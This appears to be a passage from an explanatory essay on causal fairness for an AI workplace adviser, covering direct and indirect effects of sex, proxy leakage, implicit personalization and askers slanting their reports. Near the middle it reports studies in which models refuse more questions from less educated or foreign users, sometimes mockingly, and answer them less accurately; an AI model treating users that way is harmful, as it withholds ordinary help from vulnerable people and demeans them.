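- The natural indirect effect leaves the stated sex as "man" and gives each person the risk they would run as a woman. It is 40 − 20 = 20 points.

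The direct and indirect effects add up to 28 points, two more than the total effect of 26, because they overlap. In the causal model used so far, 20% of people would be at low risk as men and at high risk as women. A tenth of them, or 2% of everyone, would be sent to the anonymous channel if either their stated sex or their risk changed alone. These people count towards both effects but only once towards the total. In a linear model, where each variable adds a fixed amount whatever the values of the others, the two effects would add up exactly to the total.

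Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa and Gillam, avoid the mismatch by defining the indirect effect as whatever remains after the direct effect, which here is 46 − 28 = 18 points. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the statisticians Robins and Greenland had already defined this quantity in 1992 as the "total indirect effect". Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. Suppose the firm deletes every trace of the asker's sex from the reports. The gap between women and men will then be 20 points if the adviser applies its rule for men to everyone, and 18 if it applies its rule for women. Pearl uses a similar example, in which a policymaker wants to predict how much sex will still affect hiring after a law stops employers from asking about it.

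A controlled direct effect is measured with the mediator held at one chosen value for everybody. If everyone is at low risk, changing "man" to "woman" raises the share sent to the anonymous channel from 0% to 10%, but if everyone is at high risk, the change makes no difference. The natural direct effect of 8 points is the average of these two effects, weighted by the shares of men at low and high risk (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0). For a specification, the separate figures are more useful than the average because they show that the fault affects only women at low risk.

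Averages can also hide individual effects that cancel out. The other model that fits the survey, in which badly placed men and well-placed women are at high risk, gives the same four percentages in the table and the same indirect effect of 20 points. But in this model the change in risk would move 40% of people towards the anonymous channel and 20% away from it. A limit on the average effect along a path, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, is therefore weaker than Chiappa and Gillam's requirement, which applies to each individual.

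### A mediator whose standing is disputed

Hardly anyone thinks that advice should ignore retaliation, but learned deference is a harder case. Suppose that 30% of men and 50% of women at the firm habitually defer to their colleagues, because managers have long praised men for speaking up and criticised women for it. Let *D* be 1 for an asker who defers. Such askers write things like "I don't want to cause trouble", and the adviser suggests that they let a staff representative raise the matter. Through the path *A* → *D* → *Y*, 50% of women get this suggestion, compared with 30% of men.

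A defender of this path could say that advice should suit the person who has to act on it. Someone who dreads confrontation may never report the claims except through a representative. A critic could reply that the adviser is adapting to the results of unfair treatment and helping to preserve them, since women at the firm will continue to be heard less often. The two could accept the same graph, equations and data and still disagree about whether *A* → *D* → *Y* belongs on the list of forbidden paths. That list must be chosen before the formula for path-specific fairness can be applied.

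The researchers who devised these methods generally admit this. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". A path from gender through a fitness test to a hiring decision may be acceptable for construction work but not for accounting. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) adds that the choice depends on how we interpret the variables. Describing *D* as "tact" instead of "learned deference" makes the same path look more acceptable.

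Kusner and colleagues make such a judgement about the Berkeley admissions figures. They consider it acceptable for sex to affect admission through choice of department if one regards that choice as under the applicant's control, whatever cultural background led to it. Deference learned from years of criticism is less plausibly a free choice.

We can't forbid a route just because its mediator has an unjust origin either, because women's extra risk of retaliation is also unjust, and advice should take it into account. The relevant difference may be that ignoring the risk would harm the asker, while ignoring her deference could harm or help her. Deciding which it would do requires a view of her interests, which the graph does not contain.

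A possible compromise is to remove only the part of her deference that her sex explains. Chiappa and Gillam do this for mediators that carry both fair and unfair information. Suppose that deference is a score, with

*D* = 4 + 2 × *A* + *U*.

A woman with a score of 7 has *U* = 1. If we keep *U* and remove the effect of sex, her corrected score is 5. This preserves the information that she is more deferential than most women, which would be lost if we discarded the score. Such a correction could remove an unfair handicap in hiring, but it could backfire in advice, because she would have to carry out a recommendation suited to someone with a score of 5 when her own score is 7.

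Some deference may also reflect real danger, as when a woman has watched the firm punish colleagues who complained. The path is then *A* → *R* → *D* → *Y*, and a specification could allow it while forbidding *A* → *D* → *Y*. But "I don't want to cause trouble" could come from either path, so the adviser would have to ask her why she is reluctant.

### Is sex separable from its effects?

The calculations above treat sex and the risk of retaliation as separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this way of modelling social groups. Causal graphs depend on modularity, which means that one can change any one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so nobody can change them without changing sex.

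Hu and Kohler-Hausmann introduce the argument with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, papal infallibility and belief in the resurrection. If the graph were modular, all Catholics could switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is confused, because such beliefs and practices help to make Catholicism what it is. They compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion rather than a different kind of water. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, because their claim is about the category.

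In another of their examples, an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be mean or irrational, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is. It would be if society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them towards the humanities. The social patterns that a graph shows as indirect effects of sex therefore make its direct effect discriminatory. A counterfactual that removes those patterns also removes the reason for objecting to the direct effect.

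This is a particular problem for the split into direct and indirect effects. In the table, 20% and 46% are the figures for men and women as they are at the firm. The other two are for women with the risks that men run, and men with the risks that women run. If greater exposure to retaliation is part of what being a woman at this firm means, removing the exposure also changes the meaning of "woman". The direct effect of 8 points and the indirect effect of 20 points each depend on one of these mixed figures. The total effect of 26 points uses neither, so it doesn't require anyone to separate sex from its effects.

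How much the objection matters depends on the mediator. Retaliation by particular managers looks like an ordinary effect, since the firm could stop it and women would still be women in every familiar sense. The expectation that women should defer is much more plausibly part of what it means to be a woman in that workplace. So the objection is strongest for *D*, where the moral standing of the path was already in dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that there is no reason to treat discrimination by sex as worse than discrimination by earlobes unless social practices constitute sex and race, or something like that is true. They do not fully defend that view of sex and race.

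Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that one can meaningfully vary race. They consider three views of what race is. If there are no races, there is nothing to vary. If history and political power created racial categories, they argue, it makes little sense to vary a person's race separately from that history. The third view, that race is a biological trait, would suit a causal model, but they consider it scientifically outdated. Their treatment of the second view is too quick, because history and power also created money, and we can study the effects of changing someone's bank balance, though race lacks the fairly clear boundaries that money has. Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, suspects that this problem is widespread, because a variable troubling enough to need protection is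 probably also hard to define and to imagine changing.

### Manipulating perceived membership

Kusner and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on sex as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, randomising the names on job applications manipulates one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people disagree about how to perceive race, so an experimenter still needs a theory of what race is before saying what the names have changed.

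The reply from Kusner and colleagues works better for a chatbot than for an employer. A tester can replace "woman" with "man" in a report and compare the answers without any theory of sex. If the risk stays the same and the advice changes, the adviser has responded to the word. But the tester cannot claim to have isolated sex from its social meaning, because the adviser learned to respond to the word "woman" from training texts full of that meaning.

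Swapping words also helps only with the direct path. In the example, it shows the 10-point difference among askers at low risk, but estimating the indirect effect still requires a claim about the world.

### Changing the past instead of intervening

Another reply is to use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all the model's equations and change the background factors, so that the imagined world has a consistent past. An intervention instead breaks one of the equations and keeps the background factors. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general method for calculating backtracking counterfactuals in causal models.

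The phone example shows how intervention and backtracking differ. An asker wrote 150 words on a phone, and the equation *L* = 200 − 80 × *D* + *U*, in which *D* stood for the device, gave *U* = 30. Suppose the report had been 230 words long. An intervention sets the length to 230 and leaves the asker on the phone. Backtracking requires an explanation that fits the equation. The asker might have used a keyboard, with *U* still 30, or might have used the phone and been much wordier, with *U* = 110. Backtracking therefore needs a rule for weighting these alternative pasts, and the choice of rule can change the answer. In an example by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the possible answers to the same backtracking question include 3, 3.5 and 4, depending on which earlier factors one changes.

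There is evidence that people reason in both ways, and von Kügelgen and colleagues intend backtracking to supplement interventions, not replace them. Using backtracking to identify causes can give strange results. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers two people who throw rocks at a bottle, where only one hits it. If we assume that neither would have thrown without the other, the throw that missed counts as a cause of the bottle's shattering.

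Backtracking from a change of sex would gain little. In most graphs, nothing causes sex except its own background factor, so changing that factor alone gives the same answer as setting sex by hand. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, therefore leave the protected attribute unchanged and ask what would explain a different outcome for the same person. Their method breaks no equation, so it doesn't need modularity and can treat sex merely as a label for a group of people.

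In their main example, an employer offers a job to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority group. A minority applicant has only one way to get an offer, while a majority applicant can get one with or without the qualifications. To generalise this, the analyst chooses an "opportunity set" *S*, which contains the changeable variables that represent a person's opportunities. One of their criteria is

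P(*S*\* | *Y*\* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*S*\* | *Y*\* = *y*, *A* = *a′*) for every *y*, *a* and *a′*,

where the asterisks mark values in the imagined world. In words, the circumstances that would lead to a given outcome must be the same for each group.

Let *S* be the risk of retaliation. The original adviser sends only high-risk people to the anonymous channel, whether they are women or men, so it passes. The adviser that also sends a tenth of low-risk women there fails, because 100% of the men it sends are at high risk but only 40/46 = 87% of the women are. The test detects this direct use of sex without requiring us to imagine a woman with a man's risk.

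But if *S* is *U*, how well placed the asker is at the firm, even the original adviser fails, because it recommends the anonymous channel to men when *U* is below 0.2 and to women when *U* is below 0.4. Bynum and colleagues also compare the effort people need to make to get a different outcome. To be advised to "report openly", a woman whose *U* is 0.1 would have to raise it by 0.3, while a man with the same *U* would have to raise it by only 0.1. Choosing *R* as the opportunity set has the same result here as declaring the path through *R* admissible, and choosing *U* has the same result as forbidding it, so backtracking avoids the metaphysical problem but still requires a moral decision about whether to allow that path.

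### What a specification can keep

Even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, their argument does not affect requirements that do not mention social groups. A specification can still require that advice stay the same when the considerations are reordered, and that the probability of recommending the anonymous channel rise with the risk of retaliation. It can also still require the same advice for two reports that state the same facts and differ only in the word "woman" or "man", because this requirement concerns how a program responds to texts and does not depend on what sex is.

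The specification could no longer use the figures of 8 and 20 points to measure how sex influences advice. It would also lose the corrected deference score and any claim about what a particular woman would have heard had she been a man. It could list admissible facts instead of admissible paths from sex. Under such a list, advice may depend on the risk of retaliation, the strength of the evidence and the asker's contract, but it must not depend on stated sex among askers for whom these facts are the same. People would disagree as much as before about whether deference belongs on the list.

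Such a list needs a rule for missing facts. If a report doesn't mention the risk, an adviser could estimate it from the asker's sex, since women at this firm are twice as likely as men to be at high risk. That would treat a woman in a secure post like a typical woman at the firm. The adviser can avoid this by asking about the risk. Sometimes, though, the answer involves the asker's sex, as when she writes, "The last woman who complained here was fired." Changing the asker's sex in that report would also weaken the evidence of danger, so the two versions do not state the same facts.

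Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams that show which social practices and meanings make up a category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on them are wrong. For an adviser, this could mean going beyond a list of facts to identify which ways of treating an asker are part of the social meaning of being a woman, such as urging her to keep the peace. It could also mean deciding when to forbid such treatment, whichever detail of her report prompts it.

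## When other details reveal the protected feature

If a specification says that advice must not depend on where the asker grew up, a developer might delete every sentence in the asker's report that states this before the adviser sees it. Other details can still reveal the asker's origin. The asker may leave out "the" where a native speaker would use it, sign with a foreign name or mention a visa. Such details are proxies, and proxy leakage is the influence a protected feature still has on advice through proxies after someone has deleted the feature itself. Proxies are common in ordinary writing. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that relatively simple programs could infer sensitive attributes from people's Reddit comments, and suggested that large language models may be better at it.

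### How much one cue gives away

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all askers grew up abroad (group 1) and half grew up locally (group 0). The cue is a missing "the", which appears in 80% of reports from group 1 and in 10% of reports from group 0, where it is usually a typing error. The adviser recommends caution, such as seeing a lawyer before reporting the colleague, with probability

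0.2 + 0.3 × *c*

where *c* is its credence that the asker is in group 1, meaning the probability it gives to this. If askers state their group, *c* is 1 or 0, so the adviser recommends caution to 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

Now the developer deletes the statement. The adviser can still work out *c* from the cue with Bayes' rule, which here amounts to asking what share of such reports come from group 1:

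*c* with the cue = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

*c* without the cue = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

It therefore recommends caution on 46.7% of reports with the cue and 25.5% of those without it. The last column of the table is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often each group's reports contain the cue.

| | Caution if the report states the group | Caution after deletion |
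|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 42.4% |
| Group 0 | 20% | 27.6% |
| Gap | 30 points | about 15 points |

Deleting where the asker grew up halves the gap but makes some people worse off. A local asker who omits "the" now has a 46.7% chance of getting the cautious advice, compared with 20% when the report includes that detail.

The adviser could produce this gap without any notion of origin. A program that recommends caution on 46.7% of reports with a missing "the" and 25.5% of the others would produce the same gap, and asking it to guess where the asker grew up would reveal nothing.

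### From wording to background to answer

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal account of the version in which the model does guess. The paper defines implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from how a question is written and tailoring the answer to it. Its first example is "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, whereas "colour" would suggest a black and white ball.

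Their graph has four variables. The text *X* determines both its meaning *S* and the background *B* that the model infers, and the answer *Y* depends on *S* and possibly on *B*. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds *b*₀ and *b*₁ for which

P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₁)).

*B* is a guess somewhere inside the model, and Jin and colleagues did not think that anyone could yet locate it and set it by hand. They therefore use what they call an indirect intervention:

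1. Choose two backgrounds and take a text written in the style of the first.
2. Rewrite the text in the style of the second, keeping its meaning.
3. Run the model on both texts and pair the answers.
4. Repeat this for many texts.

Because *S* is the same within each pair, a systematic difference between the answers must have come through *B*, provided the graph is right.

For numerical answers, Jin and colleagues compute the average difference within pairs, then repeatedly flip the signs of the differences at random. The p-value is the share of these repetitions whose average is at least as far from zero as the original average. For free-text answers, they score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 and test whether the median falls below a chosen threshold. When comparing three backgrounds, they divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by three, to get 0.017.

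Jin and colleagues applied this method to three cases, using models from 2023. The first was cultural adaptation, where they consider personalization desirable. They wrote 1,650 questions in American and British versions by swapping words such as "metro" and "tube". All seven models passed the test for personalization, with average similarities between 0.83 and 0.85. This result is hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues don't report the threshold, and a model may also give different answers to the same question.

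The second case was education, where Jin and colleagues consider personalization wrong. GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts from standard American English into African American English and into the English of second-language learners. Seven models wrote essays from the prompts, and an automatic scorer graded them. By the study's significance threshold of 0.017, six of the seven models show a significant difference in essay quality between at least two styles, although Jin and colleagues conclude that only Alpaca, a small early model, does. The direction of the difference varied between models, so it isn't evidence that models in general wrote worse essays for one group.

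The rewriting may also have changed the task. One original prompt ended "Use specific reasons to support your answer", and its African American English version ended "Why you say that?" An essay answering the second prompt could fairly give fewer specific reasons, and the difference in quality would then have come through *S* instead of *B*.

In the third case, a user stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked an unrelated factual question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.7% after a true belief and 7 points lower after a false one. For Llama 2 70B, the drop was 9.5 points. Of eight models, only GPT-3.5-Instruct showed no significant effect, and its accuracy was just 28%. Jin and colleagues think personalization here could please the user but harm society.

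They judge such cases by asking whether the tailored answer does more good than the general one, whether using the background breaks a law, and whether informed users would accept it. For the employee with the receipts, these questions could have different answers if the adviser recommends a lawyer who speaks her language than if it assumes she is timid.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) examined the inferred background more directly in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They simulated conversations in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically linked to a group, then used probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from a model's internal numbers. After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classed 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. But when the simulated user asked "What is my race?",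 the three models tested named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations. A model's own statement is therefore weak evidence of what it has inferred about a user.

### Names, dialect and signs of schooling

Stating a person's group generally affects models more than giving a name that suggests it. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, about people whose descriptions differed only in age, race and gender. When the description stated race and gender, the model favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over white men. When only a name suggested them, the effect was much smaller, though still significant for every group except Black people. These decisions were about a third party, so the results bear most directly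 on the colleague in the expense-claims case, whom the asker may well name.

Dialect can have the opposite effect from a stated racial label. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave language models texts written in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, sentenced them to death more often. Training on human feedback reduced the racism the models expressed openly but not this covert bias.

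The bias persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent in the two dialects. The models rated the African American versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The differences grew when a model rated both versions together, and grew further when the dialect was named. An employee asking for advice sends only one report, but a compliance officer might ask the same model which of two reports to investigate first.

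Signs of little schooling can affect whether a person gets an answer at all. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. Its refusals to less educated users used condescending or mocking language 44% of the time. In an example from Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, Claude declined a question about nuclear bombs from a less educated Russian but answered it correctly for someone highly educated.

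That report appeared in February 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024. The biographies also described the users' schooling and origins outright, so the experiment is more like giving a model a stored user profile than like sending it a question with spelling mistakes.

The most thorough comparison of cues is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). It tested three models, including the more recent GPT-5.2, with 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal questions such as employment law. The requests signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and the questions were chosen so that the right answer did not depend on race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model appeared to favour Black users under at least one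 cue and white users under another. Judged against the majority of cues, a tester who used only one would have got the direction of the bias wrong in about a third of cases.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when a label stated their race, in 9.7% when they wrote in African American English and in under 2% when it had only their earlier conversations. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. This suggests that Jin and colleagues' graph is missing an arrow from the form of the text directly to the answer. The indirect intervention would detect the change in advice but misclassify it as an effect of an inferred background. Either way, the advice violates a specification that protects race, but suppressing the model's guess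 would not remove the direct effect of dialect.

Cues can also change the tone of an answer without changing its main point, which a tester who compares only verdicts would miss. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a model described a politician's corruption conviction more bluntly when the question was in African American English or Singlish than when a profile stated the user's background.

### When a proxy is also a relevant fact

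Suppose the asker's superior padded the claims, and the asker writes, "My visa depends on this job." This sentence reveals her foreign origin far more surely than a missing "the". It may also be the most important fact in the report, because she could lose the right to stay in the country if she reports a superior. Good advice might tell her to speak to an immigration lawyer first. An adviser that never received the sentence might tell her to report openly.

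A filter that removes everything correlated with origin will also delete facts that should affect the advice, such as a visa the asker could lose. This is the opposite error to leakage. The specification can prevent it by listing what the asker stands to lose as an admissible fact, but the groups will then still receive different advice on average. Suppose a quarter of group 1 and nobody in the other group hold such visas, and the adviser's probability of recommending caution is 40 percentage points higher for visa holders. The groups will differ by 0.25 × 40 = 10 points even if the adviser ignores everything else about origin. An auditor who has only the group averages can't distinguish this gap from leakage.

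It can be hard to change the asker's origin while holding the relevant fact fixed. A tester can't compare the asker with a local person who has the same visa, because citizens don't need one. The tester can instead replace the visa with something that would be comparably serious to lose but reveals little about origin, such as a family home that belongs to the employer. If the adviser becomes equally cautious in both versions, it is probably responding to what the asker could lose. If it becomes much more cautious about the visa, origin may be influencing the advice. The comparison requires a moral judgment, rather than a statistical one, that the two losses are about equally serious.

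The same sentence can influence a reply both properly and improperly. The visa is a reason for the adviser to mention an immigration lawyer, but not to talk down to her or assume that she misunderstood the receipts.

### What each remedy loses

The most direct remedy is to delete cues selectively. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds statements of identity in a request, uses a language model to judge which ones the answer requires, and deletes the rest. Across four benchmarks and 18 identities, the method reduced differences in answer quality by an average of 77%. People who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites.

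The program wrongly removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and wrongly kept "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to. Most of the questions were factual and had the same answer for everyone, so 98.8% is probably too optimistic for ethical advice, where the asker's circumstances often matter. The method also leaves dialect and writing style unchanged. Unlike plain deletion, however, it can adapt the presentation afterwards and check that the content has stayed the same, so a non-native speaker could get simpler sentences but the same recommendation.

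Jin and colleagues suggest that future work could rewrite every report in a neutral style, which would remove many of the cues that selective deletion leaves behind. In the worked example, every report would then include its articles, so the adviser's credence would be 0.5 for everyone and it would recommend caution to 35% of both groups. This closes the gap, but the 35% still reflects what the adviser believes about group 1. People from group 0 would therefore get cautious advice 35% of the time, compared with 20% if they stated their group.

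A rewrite can also change the facts. "I think I saw him alter the receipts" could become "I saw him alter the receipts", which makes a hesitant witness sound certain. If the rewriter removes signs of fear, the adviser may underestimate the danger. The neutral style may still lead a model to assume a race. When prompts in standard American English contained no cue, two of the three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested guessed that nearly all the users were white. Rewriting would therefore make these models treat everyone as white, which is equal treatment but could still lead to bad advice for people whose situation differs.

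A third approach leaves the report alone and erases the attribute inside the model. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this for film recommendations. They compared a model's internal numbers in conversations with and without demographic cues, such as a mention of playground games, and averaged the differences to find a direction *v* associated with the attribute. If *h* is the list of internal numbers at some point in the model and *v* has length 1, they replace *h* with

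*h* − α(*v* · *h*)*v*.

Setting α to 1 removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *v*, and larger values subtract more than that. Yan and colleagues tried this on conversations with cues to two attributes, in 18 combinations of model and attributes. Recommendations that fitted the targeted stereotype fell significantly in seven combinations, and recommendations linked to the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven. In the cleanest case, erasing gender from a Mistral model reduced the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 points and barely changed the share linked to race. In Qwen3-8B, the shares of films linked to race and to age fell together.

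Erasure can also remove useful information. Yan and colleagues point out that a child should get films suitable for children, so erasing age could remove protection along with stereotypes. Erasing national origin from an adviser might make it worse at explaining what a visa means for the asker. Yan and colleagues tested only small models and didn't check whether a probe could still recover the attribute after erasure.

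Removing a model's inference about a user's identity may be harder than correcting it. When users had stated their identity but talked about topics stereotypical of another group, Neplenbroek and colleagues could shift the model's internal representation back towards the stated identity. When users had not stated their identity, shifting the representation towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to some questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

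Developers can also tell the model to ignore demographics. This worked fairly well for Tamkin and colleagues, whose best instructions removed most of the bias while leaving decisions 92% correlated with the original ones. Yan and colleagues studied implied cues and found that a similar instruction had little effect and sometimes strengthened the stereotype. A model can more easily disregard an explicit "Black female" than a missing "the" whose influence it doesn't detect.

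Varying proxies in tests changes neither the report nor the model, so nothing in the report is lost. But this testing can only find leaks, not fix them, and it finds only those that come through proxies the testers thought of. Realistic cues also change other features of the prompt. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect lowered the reading level of the prompts while earlier conversations raised it, and that reading level predicted the advice in all nine combinations of model and topic. They recommend using several realistic cues, measuring what else each one changes, and reporting the results separately for each.

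### Details from earlier conversations

Some chatbots store information about a user and draw on it later. The adviser is then a function *f*(*X*, *M*) of the report *X* and the memory *M*, and invariance to a feature *Z* requires

*f*(*X*(*z*), *M*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*), *M*(*z′*)) for all *z* and *z′*.

A developer who cleans only the report leaves *M*(*z*) unchanged. The employee's report may contain no cues while the memory still has an entry about her studying for a citizenship test.

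Weak cues also add up when an adviser remembers earlier conversations. Suppose the adviser in the worked example keeps texts from those conversations, and each text contains the cue with the same probabilities as before, independently of the other texts within each group. The gap is about 15 points with one text, 20 with two, and 27 with five, close to the 30-point gap when askers state their group. Real cues are rarely independent, so real gaps would probably grow more slowly.

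Evidence from actual conversations suggests that the leak may be smaller than this, and may not depend on the model inferring who the user is. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that conversation histories often led to statistically significant but limited differences between groups in high-stakes advice. The models had difficulty inferring users' demographics from the histories, and the topics of conversation explained most of the differences. An employee who once asked about immigration law could therefore get more cautious advice about expense claims even if the model never inferred her origin, and a local lawyer who had asked the same question might get the same cautious advice.

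Less is known about what happens when a model adds its own guesses to the stored information. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied the effects of personalising a model with questionnaire answers and summaries of past conversations, but told the model not to speculate further about users. Its results therefore don't cover a chatbot that reads about the citizenship test, concludes that the user is vulnerable and softens its advice for months.

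Wiping the memory would prevent this, but would also delete the record of her visa, which she mentioned in March and forgot to mention today. Jin and colleagues add that anyone who judges the use of stored background must consider how it might be used later and who else might get access to it. A developer could keep admissible facts in memory, leave out guesses about the user, and have the adviser confirm a stored fact before relying on it. The adviser would then ask whether her visa still depends on this job, and would learn if she has since become a citizen.

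## When the asker words the case to get a wanted answer

Askers usually reveal their background without meaning to, but they may slant their account on purpose. In the expense-claims case, an employee who wants to hear "don't report it" can play down what the colleague did, mention the colleague's sick child in the first sentence, and leave out that the colleague did the same thing last year.

### The hoped-for answer as a cause

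Let *K* be the relevant facts that the asker knows, *S* the answer the asker hopes for, and *V* everything else that shapes the text, such as style. Then

*X* = *h*(*K*, *S*, *V*)

and the advice is still *f*(*X*).

The facts can also influence *S*. An employee who has padded claims too has a reason to hope for "don't report it", so the hoped-for answer is a clue to the facts.

Ideally, advice would depend on *K* and not on *S*. In the notation of counterfactual invariance, *f*(*X*(*s*)) = *f*(*X*(*s′*)), where *X*(*s*) is the report the same asker would have written about the same facts if they had hoped for answer *s*.

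An adviser can't simply apply this ideal, because it has only the report. Suppose Ben knows of one padded claim and reports it. Carla knows that the colleague has padded claims for three years, but she wants to stay out of it, so she mentions only the latest one. Their reports are identical, so they get the same advice. Invariance to *S* also requires Carla's short report to get the same advice as the full report she would have written if she wanted to expose him. The adviser must therefore treat three years of padding like a single lapse, even when an asker describes all of it. The same argument applies to any fact that some asker might leave out, so exact invariance to *S* would make the adviser ignore much of what honest askers write.

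### Loaded words, missing facts and false claims

Loaded wording is the easiest device to undo. Someone can rewrite both "has been stealing from the company" and "rounded up a few receipts" as "claimed 400 euros more than he spent", if the report gives the sum. If a program *n* rewrites two reports, *x* and *x′*, as the same text, then *f*(*n*(*x*)) = *f*(*n*(*x′*)) for every adviser *f*. As with rewriting that hides an asker's background, the program must not change the facts.

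No rewriting can restore a fact that the asker left out. An adviser can still learn something from the omission if it considers why the asker might have made it. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* models a listener who allows for the fact that speakers choose what to mention. The listener's belief in a state of the world *w* after hearing *u* is proportional to

P(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*),

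where P(*u* | *w*) is the probability that the speaker would choose to say *u* if *w* were true.

Suppose half of all askers have firm evidence against the colleague. Of those who do, 90% mention it if they hope to hear "report it", but only 40% if they hope to hear "don't". Askers without firm evidence never claim to have it. If an asker mentions none, the probability that they have it anyway is 0.05 / 0.55 = 9% for someone who wants to report the colleague and 0.30 / 0.80 = 38% for someone who doesn't. To correct for the influence of *S*, the adviser has to estimate *S* and use it, much as the adviser in the phone example had to add 80 words to the count for phone reports. It would learn more by asking, "Have you seen the receipts yourself?"

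False claims are harder to handle, because rewriting the case leaves them in and the asker may answer a question with another false claim. An employee might write that a manager has already approved the extra 400 euros. An adviser with access to the firm's records could check this, but a chatbot usually can't. It can give conditional advice instead, such as "If your manager approved the payment in writing, there may be nothing to report, but otherwise use the confidential channel." Honest and dishonest askers then get the same advice, although a dishonest asker can follow whichever half is more convenient.

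### How the telling changes the verdict

The Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. A language model wrote 11 edited versions of each post, and four other models judged who was at fault, producing 129,156 judgements. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Model | Trivial edits | Change of point of view | Added persuasion | Noise floor |
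|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The noise floor here is the share of dilemmas on which three runs on the same post did not all agree. The models judged each edited post only once, and the researchers compared that verdict with the majority of the three original runs. A single run differs from the majority less often than three runs disagree among themselves, so trivial edits may still have a small effect beyond the noise.

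Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing Reddit's slang changed 21.3%. The models also received a differently worded question and different answer labels with these versions. For example, they judged whether the main person was "at fault" instead of whether the poster was "the asshole". Some of the average 24.3% change may therefore be an effect of the question.

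In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, changing only how the verdict was requested had large effects. Requesting the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%. Sending the post with no instructions, as an ordinary user might, changed 55.0%.

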